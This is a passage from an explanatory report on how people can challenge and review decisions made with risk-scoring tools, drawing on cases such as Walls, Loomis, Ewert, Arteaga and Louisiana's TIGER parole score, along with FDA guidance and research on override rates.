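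Partial disclosure also makes a decision harder to challenge. A mother who knows only that someone alleged neglect in the summer of 2025 cannot reply that she and her son were abroad during the week in question. An independent reviewer could read the full record for her and check that it belongs to the right family, but would not know about the trip. An agency should be slower to rely on information it cannot disclose if it has no other evidence, though it may still have to act at once if a child could be in immediate danger.

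### Reasons and acceptance

Most experiments on giving reasons to the public measure whether people accept the decision, not whether they can spot a mistake in it. The largest of those described here, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), asked 4,250 people in Germany to rate the fairness of official decisions about university admission, daycare places and the transfer of asylum seekers. Some participants read that an official had made the decision, and others read that it was fully automated.

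The participants saw either no reasons or one of four kinds. The table gives the wording for a mother who did not get a place at a bilingual daycare centre, and the average increase in perceived fairness across all three situations, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Reasons in the letter | Official decided | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| The authority followed the "applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
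| The general rule for allocating places | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The rule, and that the centres she chose had no places | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| The rule, and that she could have had an offer had she considered centres further away | +0.74 | +1.10 |

In one study, people rated automated decisions about half a point less fair than officials' decisions when no individual reasons were given. Giving individual reasons reduced the difference to about 0.2 points. Reasons about the person's own case are therefore worth the extra effort if an agency wants people to feel fairly treated. The study did not cover decision support, in which a tool informs an official's decision.

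The first row of the table is more worrying because a reference to the "applicable regulations" made the decision seem fairer, even though it would give the mother no information about her case. The useless notice about safeguarding procedures might well have the same effect. An agency that judged its letters by how fair people found them could then conclude that an uninformative letter was effective.

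Research on policing has also found that explanations of any kind raise trust. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may be responding to a government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains. In an experiment with 929 people by the psychologist Pfeuffer, whether the outcome was favourable was the strongest single predictor of how fair they thought an AI system was.

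People who have lost a case are the most likely to need an explanation. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

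On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it reached its recommendation. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust.

The press release does not mention any variation in whether the ruling was right, so the lower figures could be good or bad news. Suppose a court makes 100 unfavourable rulings, 20 of them wrong, and 60 people appeal when they get no explanation. With explanations, only 40 appeal. The same fall could come about in very different ways:

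| | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrong rulings | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Appeals against right rulings | 48 of 80 | 32 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
| All appeals | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The informative explanation spares many people a hopeless appeal and helps others see that they have a good one. The reassuring explanation leaves four more wrong rulings unchallenged. A court that counted only appeals could not distinguish between the two explanations, and it would have little reason to try, because both would save it the same amount of work.

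There is even less real-world evidence. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice had affected the people whose cases went through them. Researchers could start with an experiment in which each participant receives a file about an imaginary family and a notice based on it. For half the participants, one of the referrals in the notice would belong to somebody else. A good notice would lead more of these participants to object, without leading many more of the others to do so.

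## Challenging an output

Suppose the mother in the invented family replies to the notice about her son, which lists four earlier referrals. She says the two from 2025 concern a family two doors away with the same surname. If she is right, the model's log-odds fall from −0.6 to −3.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 = −1.4. The predicted chance that the authorities will remove her son drops from 35 to 20 percent, below the 30 percent threshold for a visit within a day.

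In the list of contributions, referrals added 1.20 to the log-odds relative to the average report, while her son's age added only 0.35, so the referrals were the obvious thing to check. But the list cannot show that they are wrong, because the software calculated it from the same records. Somebody has to open the two referrals and compare the child's name, date of birth and address with her son's. If the agency cannot show her another family's file, an independent person should make the comparison.

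The choice of baseline also matters here. If the list had compared her with families the agency already knows, it would have shown the four referrals lowering the score, and she might never have questioned them.

The correction also matters to the neighbours, because their own child's score is too low if the two referrals are missing from their file.

### Five grounds of challenge

Contestation means a challenge, by the affected person or someone acting for them, that can change the outcome. A wrong record is the simplest ground. The others need more than an explanation of one score:

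| Ground | What the mother might say | What an explanation of the score can show | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | Two of the referrals are about another family | How much the referrals counted | The referral records |
| Wrong inference | The referrals are ours, but one hostile neighbour made all four | That the tool counted them as four | Data on whether repeated reports from one person predict removal |
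| Missing context | The man those referrals were about has moved out | That this was not among the reasons | Evidence that he has gone, and a decision-maker who can depart from the score |
| Not valid for this group or purpose | Nobody has tested the tool on families like ours | Almost nothing | Validation results, and usually an expert |
| Unlawful use | The agency may use the score to time visits, but used it to refuse us help | Sometimes, that the tool used a forbidden feature | The legal rule, and a record of how staff used the score |

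Source code matters mainly when an inference is wrong because the program does not do what its designers intended. For instance, the program might count a single referral once for every child in the household.

### Access to the questions and answers

John Keith Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat in Kansas, and the sentencing guidelines called for probation. The LSI-R, a questionnaire-based tool, rated him high-risk. State law allowed the judge to order stricter supervision only if the tool rated him at least a moderate risk. Walls objected that he had no violent record and no drink or drug problem. His lawyer asked for the completed assessment but received only the cover page, which gave scores under general headings.

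The trial judge refused to order further disclosure. The law required disclosure of "diagnostic reports", which the judge thought only a medical provider could produce. The Kansas Court of Appeals disagreed and vacated the sentence in *State v. Walls* (2017). It held that the assessment was part of the pre-sentence report, which the defence was entitled to see. It also found a breach of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The trial judge had to rely on the score, so a defendant who could not see what it was based on had no chance to show that it was wrong.

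Walls won access to the questions, his answers and the points for each item. These are enough to find errors in the record and see which answers mattered most. The ruling excluded proprietary material, which he had not requested. The court did not designate the ruling for publication, so it carries less weight as a precedent.

Eric Loomis had more information than Walls at first, but he lost his challenge. Wisconsin prosecutors believed that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

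In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of the scores because the developer kept the weights secret. He also objected that scores built on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool used gender. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. Loomis and the judge had seen the same report, which listed 21 questions with his answers, including 12 earlier arrests. He could have corrected any wrong answers, or argued that other information showed the scores were mistaken.

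Loomis could therefore dispute the record and supply missing context, but he could not examine how the tool got from 12 arrests to "high risk". For example, Loomis thought the tool might treat being male as a cause of crime, while the state's lawyers said that it only compared men with other men. The parties could not settle the point because the method was secret. The court still concluded that using gender made the tool more accurate, even though it did not know how the tool used gender.

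### Limits on the use of COMPAS

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin restricted the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider the scores when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but may not base that decision on the scores alone, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence.

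Every pre-sentence report with COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that the weighting is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies suggest they overrate the risk posed by minority offenders. It must add that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers had not intended it for sentencing.

The warnings would help a lawyer argue that the tool was not valid for this group or purpose. But the court did not require anyone to carry out the missing validation study. A judge who is told that a score may be unreliable, but not by how much, has little idea how far to discount it.

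None of this helped Loomis, because the trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The judge's claim is almost impossible to disprove, and judges may misjudge a score's influence on them as easily as screeners do. A judge who wrote down a provisional sentence before opening the risk assessment would leave better evidence of that influence.

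Brenner, Suk Gersen and colleagues (2020), in *Constitutional Dimensions of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, report that a Michigan appeal court followed similar reasoning in 2019. They also describe a different kind of challenge, in which a Wisconsin prisoner claimed that officials kept using COMPAS for parole although they knew it was biased against Black people, and would not pay for a corrected version. A federal court declined to dismiss that claim in 2020. Because the claim rests on what the officials knew about the tool as a whole, the prisoner did not need to explain how COMPAS had arrived at any one score.

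### Who has to prove that a tool is valid

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, had spent more than 30 years in Canadian federal prisons. Staff there used five tools to assess his risk of reoffending and whether he was a psychopath. Developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. Matychuk writes in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the results can affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and chances of an escorted absence.

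Ewert objected that nobody had shown the tools to work for Indigenous prisoners, not that anyone had recorded a fact about him wrongly. Even a perfect explanation of his scores would not have supported this objection, because he needed evidence of how often other Indigenous prisoners with a given score had gone on to reoffend.

Canadian law requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is accurate. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven judges held that test results count as information, so the duty covers the validity of the tests. The service had broken the law because it had known about concerns over the tests' validity for years and had done no research into them, although such research was feasible.

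Two judges disagreed. They thought the law's accuracy requirement meant only that the service had to keep correct records, such as the scores a prisoner had actually received. On that reading, Ewert could have complained if a clerk had typed 17 instead of 7, but not if the test itself was meaningless for people like him.

Ewert lost his constitutional claims because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. That evidence was missing largely because the prison service had never done the research. He won only where the law put the burden on the prison service. Few prisoners could pay for a validation study, so who bears that burden may matter more than any explanation they receive.

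The case also took a very long time. The Yellowhead Institute, an Indigenous-led research centre, recounts that officials acknowledged the concerns and promised to consult an independent body, but never did. They closed Ewert's complaint in 2005 and said they would review their assessment tools. Two courts relied on that review when they dismissed his earlier case, and it later emerged that the service had not completed the research. Ewert eventually received a declaration that the service had broken the law, but the judgment did not change any decision about him.

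### Face recognition and evidence at trial

Risk scores usually come up at bail, sentencing or parole, while a face recognition match may help to decide whether someone is guilty. *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court case, concerned an armed robbery at a shop. Police sent footage to the New York Police Department, whose face recognition search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked out his photograph.

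Arteaga's lawyers asked for details of the software and its error rates, the photograph the analyst had searched with and any edits to it, the other candidates in the results, and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge refused, but the appeal court reversed that decision because due process entitles defendants to information that could help them test the prosecution's case. The technology was new to the courts, and nobody could tell whether the information would help Arteaga until his lawyers had seen it.

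A heatmap of the matching facial features would not have replaced this material, because it would not have shown whether the analyst had sharpened the photograph or whether another man had ranked above Arteaga. The candidate list could also have supported an argument that somebody else committed the robbery.

In August 2025, a committee of the US federal courts published a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for public comment. It would cover machine output that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same evidence from an expert would have to meet the usual reliability standard. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

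Under the proposal, a conclusion would no longer face less scrutiny because it comes from software instead of a person. But the proposal would not cover many of the outputs described here, because the federal rules of evidence generally do not apply to bail or sentencing, and state courts have their own rules. Prosecutors can also avoid this scrutiny by using a face match only to find a suspect and then relying on witnesses at trial. Those witnesses may have picked out the suspect partly because the software had found someone who looked like the person they saw.

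In *AI Evidence and Due Process*, retired judge Brian MacKenzie (2026) argues that defence lawyers should concentrate on how well a tool performs, and calls source code "the wrong target". He says defendants need independent validation, error rates for different groups, the conditions the tool was designed for and the name of an accountable person who reviewed the output. In their guidance, however, MacKenzie and Wallace expect competent lawyers to ask for source code as well.

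Performance data would usually be more useful than the code. Ewert could have read every line of code without learning whether the tests worked for Indigenous prisoners. But a fault that affects few people may not show up in performance figures. If a program miscounts referrals only for families with twins, its average accuracy will hardly change. An expert could find the fault by reading the code, or by entering data for made-up families and checking the results. The second method requires a working copy of the tool, but the vendor does not have to reveal the code.

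### Louisiana's parole score

Two months before Calvin Alexander's parole hearing in September 2024, Louisiana prison officials wrote to tell him that he was no longer eligible for parole. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. His daughter had prepared a room for him. In prison he had trained in a trade, attended anger management classes, signed up for drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record.

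In April 2025, ProPublica and the local outlet Verite News reported that a computerised tool called TIGER had rated a Louisiana prisoner a moderate risk. Under a law passed in 2024, only prisoners rated low-risk can go before the parole board. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Experts told the reporters that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude prisoners from parole.

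The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University had built TIGER about a decade earlier to help decide which classes and counselling prisoners needed. Most of its features come from a prisoner's past, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations. It has no feature for what prisoners do to rehabilitate themselves. Alexander had once violated his parole for a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew, and such violations weigh heavily in the score. Officials told him he could do nothing to change his score, which he compared to "walking into a brick wall".

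Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record, but his hearing was in 2021, when the score was one factor among many. The warden praised his work on his addiction. A board member asked him, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen said it was possible, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole.

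Allen's success does not prove that the score was wrong, because most people in a moderate-risk group may stay out of trouble. It does show the purpose of the hearing, which let him challenge the score for missing context before people who could act on what he told them. Alexander had the same kind of evidence but no one to present it to. In his case, TIGER was no longer decision support, because no person decided whether he was suitable for parole.

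A better explanation would not have helped Alexander much. He might have been told, accurately, that a parole violation decades earlier had raised his score, and a counterfactual explanation might have shown that he would have been eligible without it. But he could not have disputed the violation or changed it. An explanation could still help some people, for example by exposing a violation that belonged to another prisoner. Alexander's real objections, however, were that the tool left out his rehabilitation and that the state was using it for a purpose its developers had not intended.

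Those objections are to the law, and he would have to raise them in court. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told the reporters that the law appears to violate the constitutional ban on retroactively increasing a sentence, because prisoners like Alexander could expect a chance of parole when judges sentenced them.

The score can also work in a prisoner's favour. LSU describes a man who left Angola prison after 44 years partly because TIGER rated him low-risk. An advocate for prisoners might therefore want hearings to keep using the tool as one piece of evidence.

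Between August and mid-December 2024, the parole board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores. A later ProPublica analysis found that the board had released 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years in office, compared with 858 in the two years before. The scores do not account for all of this fall, because the 2024 law also requires a unanimous vote and three years without a disciplinary offence, Landry has appointed most of the board, and earlier reforms had already released many of the easier cases. The exclusion has continued, and *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) describes a parole system that has largely handed the board's power to an algorithm.

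### Why contestation matters

There may be good reasons to let people challenge even a highly accurate tool. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) compare several theories of fair procedure that explain why people should be able to challenge a tool and what kind of explanation they need to do so.

One reason to let people challenge an output is to correct errors. Under economic theories of law, the best procedure is the one that minimises the sum of the harm from wrong decisions and the expense of preventing them. Suppose a review costs $200 and one review in ten corrects a mistake. Each correction then costs $2,000, so the reviews are worthwhile if the average mistake does more harm than that. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this approach because a wrongly convicted person suffers an injustice that savings for everyone else do not cancel.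 On either view, people need explanations that accurately describe how the model produced its output, because false ones lead them to look for mistakes in the wrong place.

Another reason is respect for the person. A defendant can reason about the case, so the court should listen as well as decide, even if listening never changed a verdict. A judge's stated reasons have to justify the sentence, and an appeal court can overturn it if they do not. This weakens some philosophers' argument that a plausible explanation is good enough because nobody checks whether judges' stated reasons were the real causes of their decisions. If an agency plausibly but falsely attributed the score to the mother's benefits, she would use her one chance to reply to dispute something that had hardly affected it.

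The third reason is equal standing. People learn from how officials treat them whether they count as full members of society. Under this theory, what people can actually do matters, and not everyone has the money, time or knowledge to challenge a tool. Alexander, for example, cannot read or write, so he would need another prisoner to read even an excellent written explanation to him. Metikoš and van Domselaar favour this approach but warn that a friendly explanation may make people feel heard without the error being corrected. They call such explanations "procedural sedatives". They therefore argue that explanations should be specific to the case and true to the model, even if that sometimes means using a simpler and less accurate tool.

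The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) starts from people's interest in being able to speak up for themselves within institutions that have power over them. To do that, they need to know the rules in advance, so they can plan, and to find out afterwards how officials applied them, so they can object to mistakes. Her account helps explain what was wrong with Alexander's treatment beyond any inaccuracy in the score, because he had planned his years in prison around what the parole board had asked of him, and the state then stopped counting it.

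These theories do not always agree. If challenges to a tool almost never succeeded, the economic argument for hearing them would fail, but the arguments from respect and equal standing would still hold. If challenges often succeeded, but only for people with lawyers, the economic argument might hold while the other two failed. An agency that defends its procedure only by the number of errors it corrects may overlook people who never managed to object.

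### From an explanation to a correction

The mother in the invented family has a good explanation and a strong case, but her challenge can still fail. The social worker is coming tomorrow and the agency has ten days to reply, so even a successful challenge will not delay the visit. It can prevent the two wrong referrals from raising her son's score next time, but only if staff correct the source record as well as the score. Otherwise, the mistake will return when the software next reads the database.

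People also need help to challenge an output. Walls's lawyer, for example, knew which statute to cite. Prisoners rarely have a lawyer at Louisiana parole hearings, according to ProPublica, although before the recent changes those who did were more likely to win release. A validity challenge may also need an expert.

The person who hears the challenge must be independent and able to change the decision. Ewert first complained to the organisation that used the tools, and it closed the complaint without doing the research. Louisiana's parole board could listen to Allen because it had the power to disregard his score, a power it has since lost.

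Finally, a successful challenge has to lead to a remedy. Walls got a new sentencing hearing, for which his lawyer had the full assessment, and Ewert got a declaration. For the mother, a remedy would include a corrected record, a new score, a written withdrawal of the urgent flag and a message to any other agency that had received the flag.

Challenges can fail at several stages, and the losses multiply. Suppose an agency has wrong records on 100 families. Eighty families notice the mistake, half of those reply in time, and half of the replies reach someone with the power to act, so the agency corrects 20 records. A perfect explanation that let all 100 families notice would raise the number of corrections only to 25, while helping all 80 to reply in time would raise it to 40. This agency should fund a helpline before it improves its explanations, but an agency whose notices gave families no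 information would have to start with the notices.

### Trade secrets

*How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the risk tools US state governments use come from private companies. The companies argue that if they had to publish their work, competitors could copy it and nobody would then pay to develop better tools. The developer of COMPAS treats the tool's weights as a core part of its business.

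A court can order a company to disclose information to the defence without making it public, by issuing a protective order that forbids the defence to pass it on. Nguyen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who argues that the rules protecting trade secrets come from civil disputes and are harmful and unnecessary in criminal cases. Similarly, in *Flores v. Stanford*, a lawsuit over parole in New York, Cynthia Rudin examined COMPAS as an expert witness under strict confidentiality. This arrangement protects the company reasonably well but is less satisfactory for defendants, who have to find an expert and may not be allowed to hear everything the expert learns.

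Much of what people need to challenge an output is not secret. A prisoner's own answers are facts about the prisoner, and error rates describe how a tool performs rather than how it works. MacKenzie notes that regulators in medicine, aviation and finance require evidence of performance without making companies publish their code.

The points for each answer are harder to classify. The Kansas judges ordered disclosure of these points but excluded proprietary material in the same ruling. Yet if a tool only adds up points, enough completed forms will reveal the whole formula. The invented model has four weights and a constant, so five families with suitably different records could calculate all five numbers by comparing their exact percentages. A company that sells such a tool and fully explains each score cannot keep the formula secret for long.

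A government can avoid the conflict by not buying secret tools. Brenner and colleagues report that Nevada and South Dakota use published arithmetic for parole decisions. They also cite a study in which a formula using only age and the number of earlier offences predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, so the public may lose little accuracy by rejecting secret tools. An agency that wants a commercial product can require disclosure in the contract. Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that some suppliers may then charge more or decline to bid, but an agency can find that out before it signs. Defendants have no say in the contract and should not bear the consequences of a bad one.

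### Gaming the score

The fear that people will manipulate a tool is not a good reason to hide how much weight it gives to past arrests or referrals, since nobody can undo them. Even where people can change what a tool measures, manipulation does harm only if the risk stays the same. A prisoner might join a treatment programme only to improve a score, but if the treatment works, the prisoner has also become less dangerous.

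The concern is more serious where a tool relies on what people say about themselves. One COMPAS questionnaire asks people how far they agree that they feel very close to some of their friends. Many could guess the better answer without seeing the weights, so keeping the weights secret offers limited protection even there. An agency could check such answers against other evidence or drop the questions. It could also wait until after the assessment to tell the person concerned how each answer affected the result. They could then correct a mistake but could not go back and give a more flattering answer.

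Louisiana's score is made up mostly of past events, so prisoners cannot manipulate it, but they also cannot improve it by behaving well. Alexander told ProPublica that people in prison had lost hope of reducing their time and had turned to drugs and violence.

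## Reviewing decisions made with a tool

Most people never challenge a decision, so agencies also rely on their own staff to find mistakes. A supervisor may have to approve a decision before it takes effect. A second reader may work through the same case without seeing the first reader's answer. A tribunal usually reviews the decision months later and depends heavily on the records made at the time.

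### What the file needs to contain

On the morning the social worker decided to visit the invented family urgently, the software showed a predicted chance of 35 percent, above the 30 percent threshold for a visit within a day. Suppose the agency then removes the two referrals that belonged to the neighbours, which lowers the prediction to 20 percent. A supervisor who opens the file a month after the visit would see the lower figure, and the social worker would seem to have broken the rule.

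The file therefore has to preserve the output as the worker saw it. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, could study how Allegheny County's workers handled faulty scores because they had both the score on the screen and the score that correct data would have produced. A reviewer needs several other things too:

| What to keep | In the invented case | What it tells a reviewer |
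|---|---|---|
| Output as shown | 35 percent, with the list of contributions | What the worker was responding to |
| Model version and threshold | Version 3, urgent visit at 30 percent | Whether a later change explains a different score |
| Evidence | The four referrals and the nursery's report | Whether the records were right, and what the tool left out |
| Worker's view before the score | "Visit this week" | Whether the score changed the decision |
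| Reasons for following or overriding | "History of referrals, so going tomorrow" | Whether the worker considered the case or just the number |

Prison services differ in what they ask staff to write down. The Utah Department of Corrections requires staff to justify in writing any decision to place a prisoner at a level other than the one the assessment indicates. At the Georgia Department of Corrections, an algorithm produces a security level from weighted factors, and the warden or a designated colleague approves it, commenting "if necessary". If the warden approves a level without comment, nobody can tell from the file how long the warden spent on the case.

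### Which cases to review, and what a reviewer can change

During the period that Cheng and Chouldechova studied, only a supervisor could close an Allegheny report with a placement score of 18 or more. The supervisor could catch a worker who was wrong to want a high-scoring report closed, but the rule did not cover a worker who relied on a score of 4 to close a report about a child in danger. Complaints would not reveal that mistake either, since the family may be glad that nobody came. An agency needs to review some cases at random, including ones where the worker and the tool agreed.

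Reviewers also need to know which overrides involved judgement. The Alabama Department of Corrections (2026) distinguishes *discretionary* overrides, where staff think another custody level is appropriate, from *mandatory* ones, which policy requires. Counting them together would make staff look more independent of the tool than they are.

Sometimes a reviewer has to correct a record as well as a decision. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) reports a case described by Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform, a Michigan charity. A young man did not get parole because prison staff had classified him as a gang member. A re-evaluation found that he had not been involved with the gang for years. Staff removed the label, and he joined a programme and went home. A reviewer who could only check whether staff had followed the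 rules when they applied the label might have left him in prison.

Tribunals often have narrower powers than supervisors. For example, the tribunal that hears appeals against UK barring decisions does not simply decide the case again.

### Authority, time, competence and evidence

Human review is meaningful if the reviewer has the authority to change the decision, enough time to consider it, the competence to judge both the case and the tool, and access to evidence that doesn't come through the tool. A review can fail if any one of these is missing. Louisiana's parole board has experience and can read a prisoner's file, but it no longer has the authority to hear someone with a moderate score. A barring caseworker has authority but may not have time to read a file of several hundred pages. If the caseworker reads only the AI summary, a second caseworker who reads the same summary adds little.

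UK safeguards for automated decisions apply when there is no meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* gives 29 May as the end of the consultation. According to legal commentary on recruitment from Chambers, the central requirement is that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A supervisor who reads the file a week after a prisoner's transfer may be able to reverse it, but this later review does not make the original decision less automated.

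Organisations do not apply this idea consistently, according to the draft impact assessment that accompanied the guidance (ICO, 2026). That is unsurprising, because it is easier for a manager to record that a person approved each decision than to establish whether that person was in a position to refuse.

The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for face recognition and similar identification at a distance. Once the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply, users generally won't be allowed to act on a match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

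### The US test for medical software

Under US law, software that makes recommendations to health professionals normally counts as a medical device, overseen by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

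FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how a developer can meet this criterion. The professional should know what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. The developer should describe in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in clinical studies, including any patient groups for whom its performance is untested or varies a lot. For each patient, the software should also point out missing or unexpected data.

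One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up for people with a chronic lung disease, based on their age and how far they walk. It would show the doctor the patient's average step count, how that compares with the average for similar patients, and how many days of data were missing. A doctor who knows that the patient didn't wear the step counter for a fortnight can then discount the result. None of this requires the source code, and the FDA expects the same information whether or not the software is proprietary.

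Software for urgent decisions fails the test however well the developer explains it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check its output. For instance, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few familiar measurements, but it would oversee a similar tool that predicted an event in the next 24 hours. In its guidance, the FDA also considers how automated the software is. National Law Review warns developers that "time-critical" could describe many health care settings.

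Software that fails the test is not banned, but the FDA oversees it as a device. This principle is sensible, because a regulator should examine a tool more closely if the people using it cannot. Child protection tools in the United States have no comparable regulator. If they did, Douglas County's tool would probably fail the test, because some workers did not know which records it used. Larimer County's might do better, although its designers kept secret which features the model had retained.

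One weakness of the test is that it depends on what the software is intended to let professionals do. The FDA says only that developers may need to test with users "in some cases" whether they can actually do this. Clinicians who saw which parts of an X-ray a biased model had used still followed many of its wrong predictions. X-ray software is regulated as a device regardless of this test because it analyses medical images, but the same thing could happen with software that is not regulated.

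### What an override rate hides

Agencies often treat overrides as proof that staff are thinking for themselves. Suppose a tool recommends a yes-or-no decision in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50. Reviewers override 30 of the recommendations, and half of these overrides are right:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 935 | 35 | 970 |
| Overridden | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

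The reviewers correct 15 errors and add 15, so there are still 50 wrong decisions. They are not careless. If they had picked 30 cases at random, they would have found only one or two of the tool's errors. But an override of a correct recommendation creates a new error, so more than half of the overrides have to be right before the total falls:

errors after review = E + O × (1 − 2q)

Here E is the number of errors the tool made, O is the number of overrides and q is the share of overrides that are right. With the same 30 overrides, and so the same override rate of 3 percent, the final number of errors could range from 20, if every override is right, to 80, if every one is wrong.

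The total can also stay the same when a review has improved decisions. If the 15 corrected errors were missed cases of children in danger and the 15 new ones were unnecessary visits, most people would think the review worthwhile. An agency should therefore count missed cases and false alarms separately.

### Samples and test cases

To estimate the errors that nobody overrode, the agency could ask experienced staff to re-examine all 30 overrides and a random 200 of the other 970 cases. They would expect to find about seven errors among the 200, giving an estimate of about 34 among the 970. The true number could easily be from about 20 to 65, so the agency would need a larger sample to notice a modest improvement. But even this rough estimate is more informative than the override rate.

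Staff who review decisions should form their own view before they see the score or the original decision. They should also judge the decision on the evidence available at the time, because later events may not show whether it was right.

Test cases avoid this problem because the agency knows the answer in advance. It could take closed cases, give some of them a score based on another family's referrals, and see whether reviewers notice. The agency should use these cases in training rather than mix them with live reports.

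A good test set needs many correct scores as well as wrong ones, because reviewers can introduce errors by overriding correct scores. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of the tool's 50 errors, leaving 20. If they also override 2 percent of the 950 correct scores, they add 19 errors, for a total of 39. If they override 5 percent, the total is about 68, more than the 50 there would have been without review. A test with only 20 correct scores could not reliably distinguish between these two override rates, because a reviewer who wrongly overrides 5 percent would get all 20 right about a third of the time.

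### How often people override

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software assigns a risk level, and the level helps determine how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. Officials told the New York Times that officers accept the software's risk level about 95 percent of the time (Satariano and Toll Pifarré, 2024, *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her*).

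Officers may accept the software's risk level because they defer to it too much, or because it usually gives a reasonable answer. The article describes a judicial review of 98 killings, in which 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. Each of those cases deserves a careful look, because an officer could have raised the level. But a review that starts from deaths cannot show how often the low ratings were right, or how many women were protected because an officer raised a rating. The Spanish authorities would need to examine a random sample of the cases in which officers accepted the level.

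Override rates can also change because the staff change. Cheng and Chouldechova compared two groups of Allegheny screeners using reports from December 2016 to December 2019. Senior screeners had handled at least 300 reports before the tool was introduced and at least 300 after. Junior screeners had started after it was introduced and had also handled at least 300. When reports had the same displayed score and similar characteristics, senior screeners were more likely than junior screeners to investigate. Junior screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely.

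Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners compensated for wrong scores. This partly answers the worry that newer staff, who had never worked without the tool, would rely on it too much and be worse at noticing its mistakes, but it does not prove that there is no difference. Cheng and Chouldechova still recommend that agencies with high staff turnover find ways to preserve what experienced workers know.

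In the courts, who benefits from overrides matters as much as how many there are. In Kentucky, judges' overrides disadvantaged Black defendants. Cheng and Chouldechova cite research in which giving judges a risk assessment led to harsher sentences for relatively poor defendants but not for affluent ones. An agency that published a single override rate for all defendants would miss both patterns.

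In an online experiment, members of the public predicted how defendants awaiting trial would behave. Those who saw a tool's risk assessment made less accurate predictions than the tool, and they could not judge how accurate they or the tool had been. Judges know far more about defendants than these participants did, but they seldom learn whether they were right to override a tool.

### Green's objection to human oversight

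Ben Green, who ran that experiment with Yiling Chen, thinks governments rely on human oversight far too readily. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee public-sector tools. He argues that these policies assume people can spot a tool's errors, while most of the evidence suggests they cannot do so reliably. The promise of oversight then makes a flawed tool seem safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

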